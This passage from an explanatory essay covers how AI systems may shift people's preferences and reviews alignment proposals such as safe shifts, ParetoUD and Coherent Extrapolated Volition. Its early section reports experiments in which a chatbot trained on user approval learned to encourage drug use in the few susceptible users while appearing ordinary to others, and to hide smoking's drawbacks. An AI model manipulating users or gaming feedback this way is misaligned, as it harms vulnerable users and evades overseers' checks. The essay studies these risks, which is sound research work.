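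In the model, the assistants rely on an outdated record of people's values and hold people back by accident, without gaining anything from it. This pull towards past values is an assumption. Sycophantic chatbots make it plausible, because they affirm what users already think, but nobody seems to have measured its strength. The model also treats every change in norms as one that people should follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that an attachment to older values could then protect people.

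### Evidence of change for the sake of the score

So far, the evidence for this comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on approval from users simulated by other language models. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it within a few rounds of training.

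Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to such encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from clues about their character and gave the others ordinary advice. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

Most of these results don't involve a change of preference. The therapy conversations had only one exchange, so the chatbot was exploiting weaknesses that users already had. One set-up comes closer, with users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic.

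Their experiments show that a system can learn through training to influence the source of its feedback, at least when the feedback is easy to influence. No study described so far shows a deployed system changing real people's tastes because the change raised its score. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. The small, fading effects in experiments on Spotify and other platforms suggest that if recommenders do use strategies to change tastes, those strategies are not very effective.

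### The case for a fixed target

Developers have reasonable grounds for treating preferences as fixed, even if they know that preferences sometimes change.

Many preferences are stable. Liking for sweetness seems to be, and most participants in the kidney study answered easy cases consistently. People's preferences for code that runs and translations that keep the original meaning are also unlikely to change much. A single recording of preferences like these may remain useful for years.

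It is hard to know which preferences are stable. Keswani and colleagues found that some people answered identical questions much more consistently than others. A preference that is stable without AI may also change when a system benefits from the change. A listener might keep giving style B a 4 for decades if they never hear it. A fixed target is therefore easiest to defend for preferences that people have kept through long and varied exposure, and hardest for unfamiliar styles and new uses of AI.

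Another defence is that companies retrain their systems often, so no record stays in use for long. This works well against stale targets, and in the population model faster updating reduces the lag. But a new model doesn't always come with new data about preferences. *StalePO* (2026) describes companies that translate millions of text segments a month and can't afford to have people edit a fresh set of translations for each new model, so they train it on corrections to an older model's output. Those corrections are out of date because the software has improved, not because tastes have changed, but a company that reuses old data will miss changes in taste too.

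Collecting new preference data doesn't undo a system's influence either. After 15 exposures to style B, a new survey would correctly record that the listener prefers B to A, with no sign that they once gave B a 4. Bob the conspiracy theorist would likewise ask for more conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want.

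The last defence, that a fixed target removes some incentives to influence people, is correct. In the example with two styles, a system that values B at 4 forever gains nothing by teaching the listener to like it. But the system can still change people by accident, and it may gain from preventing changes they would welcome, like the robot that keeps its partner away from the onions.

This protection is also hard to combine with frequent retraining. A target that the company keeps updating is no longer fixed, and the incentive returns if training rewards a system for what happens after the update. A recommender that its developers keep retraining to maximise a month's viewing gains from tastes that its users develop during that month, while a chatbot trained to get a high score for its next answer does not.

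## Proposals for aligning AI with preferences that move

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an AI system up to date with people's preferences without rewarding it for changing them. Mere exposure is a hard test for these proposals because it can change people's tastes without deception or pressure. If a music feed plays a lot of trance and listeners come to like it, there may be no single bad act to detect.

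### Safe shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to predict, before a recommender is released, how it would change its users' preferences. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people picked. From a user's history, the model estimates the user's preferences at the next step and uses them to predict the next choice. Adding that choice to the history and repeating the process simulates the user's future preferences and choices under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

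Developers then compare this future with "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be a problem. The paper uses two. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would happen under a recommender that picked items at random, which the researchers use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is the average of

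*D* = Σ (*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*w*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, *u*ₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender and *w*ₜ is the user's preferences under the safe shift. A large *D* means that the recommender serves tastes the person would not otherwise have had. To penalise this during training, the researchers add up three scores for the items users pick: their value to the users as they are, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with random recommendations.

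The method was tested on simulated users, whose true preferences were known. The table compares recommenders that consider only the next choice with recommenders that plan ahead.

| How users value what they pick | Next choice only, no penalty | Plans ahead, no penalty | Next choice only, with penalty | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
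| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead drove users' tastes into one narrow region and got the most engagement. The penalty largely prevented this narrowing, but engagement fell by 30 percent, a drop the paper calls slight. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to increase that sum.

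In a harder test, they trained the recommenders that planned ahead using only the learned model of users. The penalty still raised the true sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and that is the recommender a company would most need to catch.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they chose one in which a recommender could gain by changing users' preferences. The simulated users also moved towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, which is a different process from growing fond of something through repetition.

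With mere exposure, the effect of penalizing preference shifts depends heavily on which shift counts as safe. For the listener who always rates style A 6 and whose rating of style B rises with exposure from 4 to 7, playing only B overtakes playing only A in total score at the 25th track if there is no penalty. Suppose the service also adds the rating the listener would have given each track after a random feed of half A and half B. That feed would also have raised their rating of B, but half as fast, so the penalty only delays the crossover to the 36th track. If the service adds the listener's initial ratings as well, B never gets ahead, because it scores at most 7 + 7 + 4 = 18 per track, the same as A, and can't make up its early losses.

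A random feed pulls everyone's taste towards the average of the catalogue, so it isn't neutral either. Deezer receives far more AI-made music than its listeners play. A recommender that picked at random from its new uploads would expose listeners to much more of this music, and the method would treat the resulting taste as natural.

Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from safe shifts as a reason to investigate, but they don't claim that safe shifts are good for people. Developers can also add other shifts to the list. This reply answers the objection if developers use the method as an audit. It is less convincing if they use the comparison as a training penalty, because training then suppresses harmless changes along with harmful ones.

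### The preferences people would have had without AI

In their later work on the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues turn a similar comparison into a complete objective, natural shifts reward. It judges each action by the preferences the person would probably have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing:

Σₜ Σθ *P*(θₜ = θ | no action by the AI) · *r*(*a*ₜ, θ).

Judging a system by the preferences a person would have had without AI avoids some lock-in, because those preferences can change over time. If a listener's friends would have got them into style B by March anyway, the service can start playing it in March. But the system gets no credit for helping people go further than they would have without it. It can also still pressure them. Derek Parfit's would-be poet would have kept his ambition without AI, so the system drives him to pursue it and into a life he hates.

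The objective requires knowing what people would have been like without the AI. A company can estimate this for its own recommender by withholding it from a random group of users. But it can't withhold all AI from them, since they still read chatbot prose, hear playlists in cafés and talk to friends who use AI. Words that chatbots use unusually often have already become more common in unscripted podcasts. Records from before chatbots became popular provide a baseline for prose without them, but that baseline will eventually be too old to use as a target.

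Comparing one system at a time can also miss an influence that several systems share. Suppose five music services each supply a fifth of someone's listening, and 30 percent of the tracks on each are AI-made. If the person replaces one service with more time on the other four, 30 percent of what they hear is still AI-made. Testing each service separately would show no influence, even if together they had created the person's taste for AI music. Companies could withhold recommendations from the same people on several services at once, but competitors would have to cooperate.

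Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. They argue that where inaction is especially hard to define, developers have more reason to be cautious about influence. This advice is sound but doesn't supply the missing baseline.

### Forbidding influence

A stricter objective, constrained real-time reward, lets the system pursue high ratings only through plans under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Under the exposure rule, a person's taste settles at the average of what they are exposed to, so a music service would have to play each style in the proportion the listener would have heard anyway. For someone who would have heard one jazz track in ten, the service could pick better jazz, but it couldn't raise the share to two in ten.

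Even offering better jazz might break the rule, because in a DR-MDP being bored with a song for an afternoon can also count as a preference change. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, doing nothing is the only optimal plan under this objective.

Kanwal and Tran consider preventing all influence an implausible goal. A defender of that goal could instead ban only lasting changes above a certain size. This would be more practical, but someone would have to decide where to set the limit.

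### Influence that every version of the person accepts

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows a system to follow a plan that changes a person if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates the plan at least as highly as inaction. Among the plans that pass this test, the system rejects any plan if another is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

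This often leaves only inaction. The original Bob, for example, vetoes any plan that includes a conspiracy theory, so the only option left is to do nothing, which the converted Bob would hate. Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, so the AI trainer has to leave her on the couch too.

Mere exposure makes agreement harder because each new taste it can produce adds another version of the listener with a veto. The outcome also depends on what counts as inaction. If the listener would otherwise play style A, their original self vetoes every track of style B. If they would otherwise sit in silence, which every version of them rates 0, no version vetoes any mix of A and B, and ParetoUD gives no reason to prefer one mix to another.

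Kanwal and Tran object that if inaction always satisfies a rule, the rule will often recommend only inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive, but reply that if no action is clearly good, developers should reconsider whether to build the system. That reply is reasonable for a system that might convert people to conspiracy theories but poor for a music service, since few people would want a service that could never introduce them to anything they didn't already like.

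### One idealised set of preferences

A developer could instead choose one version of the person and serve only that one, which Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. The best-known example is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that a future superintelligent AI act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we want to be and had developed further together. The target is humanity's shared wishes, so individual wishes count for more where they agree.

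Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision, but he really wants box B. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to character. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by that wish once his hatred had faded, the wish isn't part of his extrapolated volition.

A listener's taste is harder to extrapolate than Fred's choice of box. Fred has one fact wrong, and there is one way to correct it, but a listener who doesn't yet like trance may not be wrong about anything. Hearing 15 trance tracks would also lead them to a different taste than hearing 15 folk tracks. Asking what they would like if they knew more doesn't specify which tracks they would have heard.

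*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that aiming for people's informed preferences works when preferences change through learning or reasoning. But when preferences drift or adapt to people's surroundings, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky's partial reply is that when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, which he calls "spread", the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also sets a higher standard for steering people towards something than for warning them off it. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

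For music, this suggests keeping many styles available. But a service still has to choose the next track, and its choices affect which taste the listener develops. It also has no reliable way to work out anyone's idealised preferences, whereas Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a full readout of a person's brain state, or at least an approximate model of their mind. He thinks people helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that seems a sensible limit for present assistants too.

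### Limits on how people change

Kanwal and Tran focus on how a system may change people's preferences. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, the system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, while meeting five conditions:

- The person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict more than a set amount.
- Looking back at the end, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened.
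- The person's preferences stay within set limits of a baseline.
- The person's factual beliefs don't become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it protects their future options.

Mere exposure would easily pass several of these conditions. Coming to like trance needn't involve a false belief or a conflict of values, and people usually approve of a new taste once they have it. Most of the work therefore falls to the third condition, bounded influence. At each step, it measures

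Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θₜ with the system, average θₜ under the baseline),

where *d* is a measure of distance. One limit applies to the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period and another to Δ(*t*) at each step. Kanwal and Tran describe the second as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment. The first counts a lasting change again at every step, so even a small permanent change in taste would eventually exceed a fixed total.

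Comparing averages can also hide a large effect. If a service keeps matching the share of AI-made items to each user's current taste, the exposure rule implies that every user eventually loses all variety while the average taste stays the same. If the baseline had that same average, the formula would give an influence of zero, but comparing the full range of outcomes would reveal the change.

The framework helps separate what the AI does from how designers present it, so developers can test each on its own. For example, a service's autoplay setting may expose people to more new music than the algorithm's choice of songs does.

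The framework's main weakness is that Kanwal and Tran don't specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline varies. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, using no intervention as the baseline could protect the preferences that need to change. They reply that these choices involve value judgments that are left unstated in other methods, and that stating them lets people examine them. They also think that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so something simpler could be enough for a tool that affects its users only briefly.

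Tomašev and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism for personal assistants. In their simulations, an assistant's pull towards a user's past values weakens when the user is out of step with current conditions and returns once the user has caught up. This helped users adapt after a sudden change in social norms, but unless the assistant also updated its record of their values faster, the returning pull drew them back towards the old ones. The mechanism depends on knowing which values suit current conditions, which the simulation supplies but a real assistant would have to infer from indirect signals.

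### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standards for its role rather than with preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that RLHF already does something like this, because its raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than say what they personally want. The assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but would use them as information about how to help.

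On their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and leaves hard choices to that person. It lets the person's values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them, and respects other people's values. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 conference talk, draws a similar lesson from human societies, which align people's behaviour through shared rules about what is acceptable rather than by giving everyone the same preferences.

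Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out standards of this kind in *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They ask Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. They expect to revise the document as their understanding improves.

Standards for a role can distinguish between cases that ratings treat as the same. A good record-shop assistant may play a customer something unfamiliar that the customer grows to love. An assistant who hides the other records to clear unsold stock is doing the job badly, even if the customer ends up equally happy. But such standards are less helpful when hundreds of plays, each acceptable on its own, change someone's taste.

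Exposure could also change the standards raters apply. Commercial chatbots have been getting friendlier, and people who talk to them every day may come to expect that much warmth from any good assistant. Raters would then judge responses differently even if the written instructions stayed the same. Publishing the instructions helps, because people can see and dispute changes to the text, but it won't reveal a change in what raters understand by "warm".

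A single company's standards might also make its users more alike. When Tomašev and colleagues added values set by the developer to their model, local cultures became less distinct even without strong social influence between users. They suggest that principles that vary with context might help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise favour different norms for different AI systems. But variety protects local cultures only if people have a real choice of systems, and someone would still have to decide which local norms deserve protection.

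### What companies could do now

Companies can start measuring their chatbots' effects on users before these arguments are settled. The simplest step is to collect ratings after several weeks of use as well as on the first day. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier chatbots lost most of their lead in ratings within a month, so training on late ratings would have rewarded friendliness much less. But late ratings come from people whose preferences the chatbot may already have changed. To check for this, developers could ask users of a different version to rate the same conversations, and test everyone again after a break.

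A company could learn how its users might otherwise have changed by withholding its system from a comparison group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it would need about 1,570 people in each group, which is easy for a service with millions of users. To avoid depriving people of a useful service, the company could withhold only the feature it wants to test. The result would still measure only one system's effect on people who are exposed to many others, but it would be better evidence than a log of clicks.

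Varied exposure can stop a service from narrowing what people hear. Suppose a service matches four fifths of its tracks to a user's current taste and splits the rest evenly between AI-made and human-made music. Every user then keeps hearing at least 10 percent of each kind. But under the exposure rule, average taste also drifts towards an even split, whatever people liked to begin with, so a company that chooses the mix also influences taste. It could instead let users choose the mix, or vary it at random between users to measure how each mix affects their taste.

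Users could control which changes to their preferences a service encourages, as well as which items it shows them. Someone might ask a service to introduce them to new music but not encourage them to confide in it. Carroll and colleagues note that the DR-MDP can't express such wishes directly, and suggest extending it to do so. These wishes may change too, as Alice's did when she asked for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse it. One compromise would let her cancel the earlier instruction after a day's delay, so that a momentary craving couldn't override it but she wouldn't be bound by it forever.

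Controls are of little use to people who don't notice their taste changing. A music service could show a listener that electronic music had grown from a tenth of their listening to a third since January, and how much of it the service had played automatically. It could then offer a month without automatic recommendations, so the listener could see which of the new songs they still chose to play.
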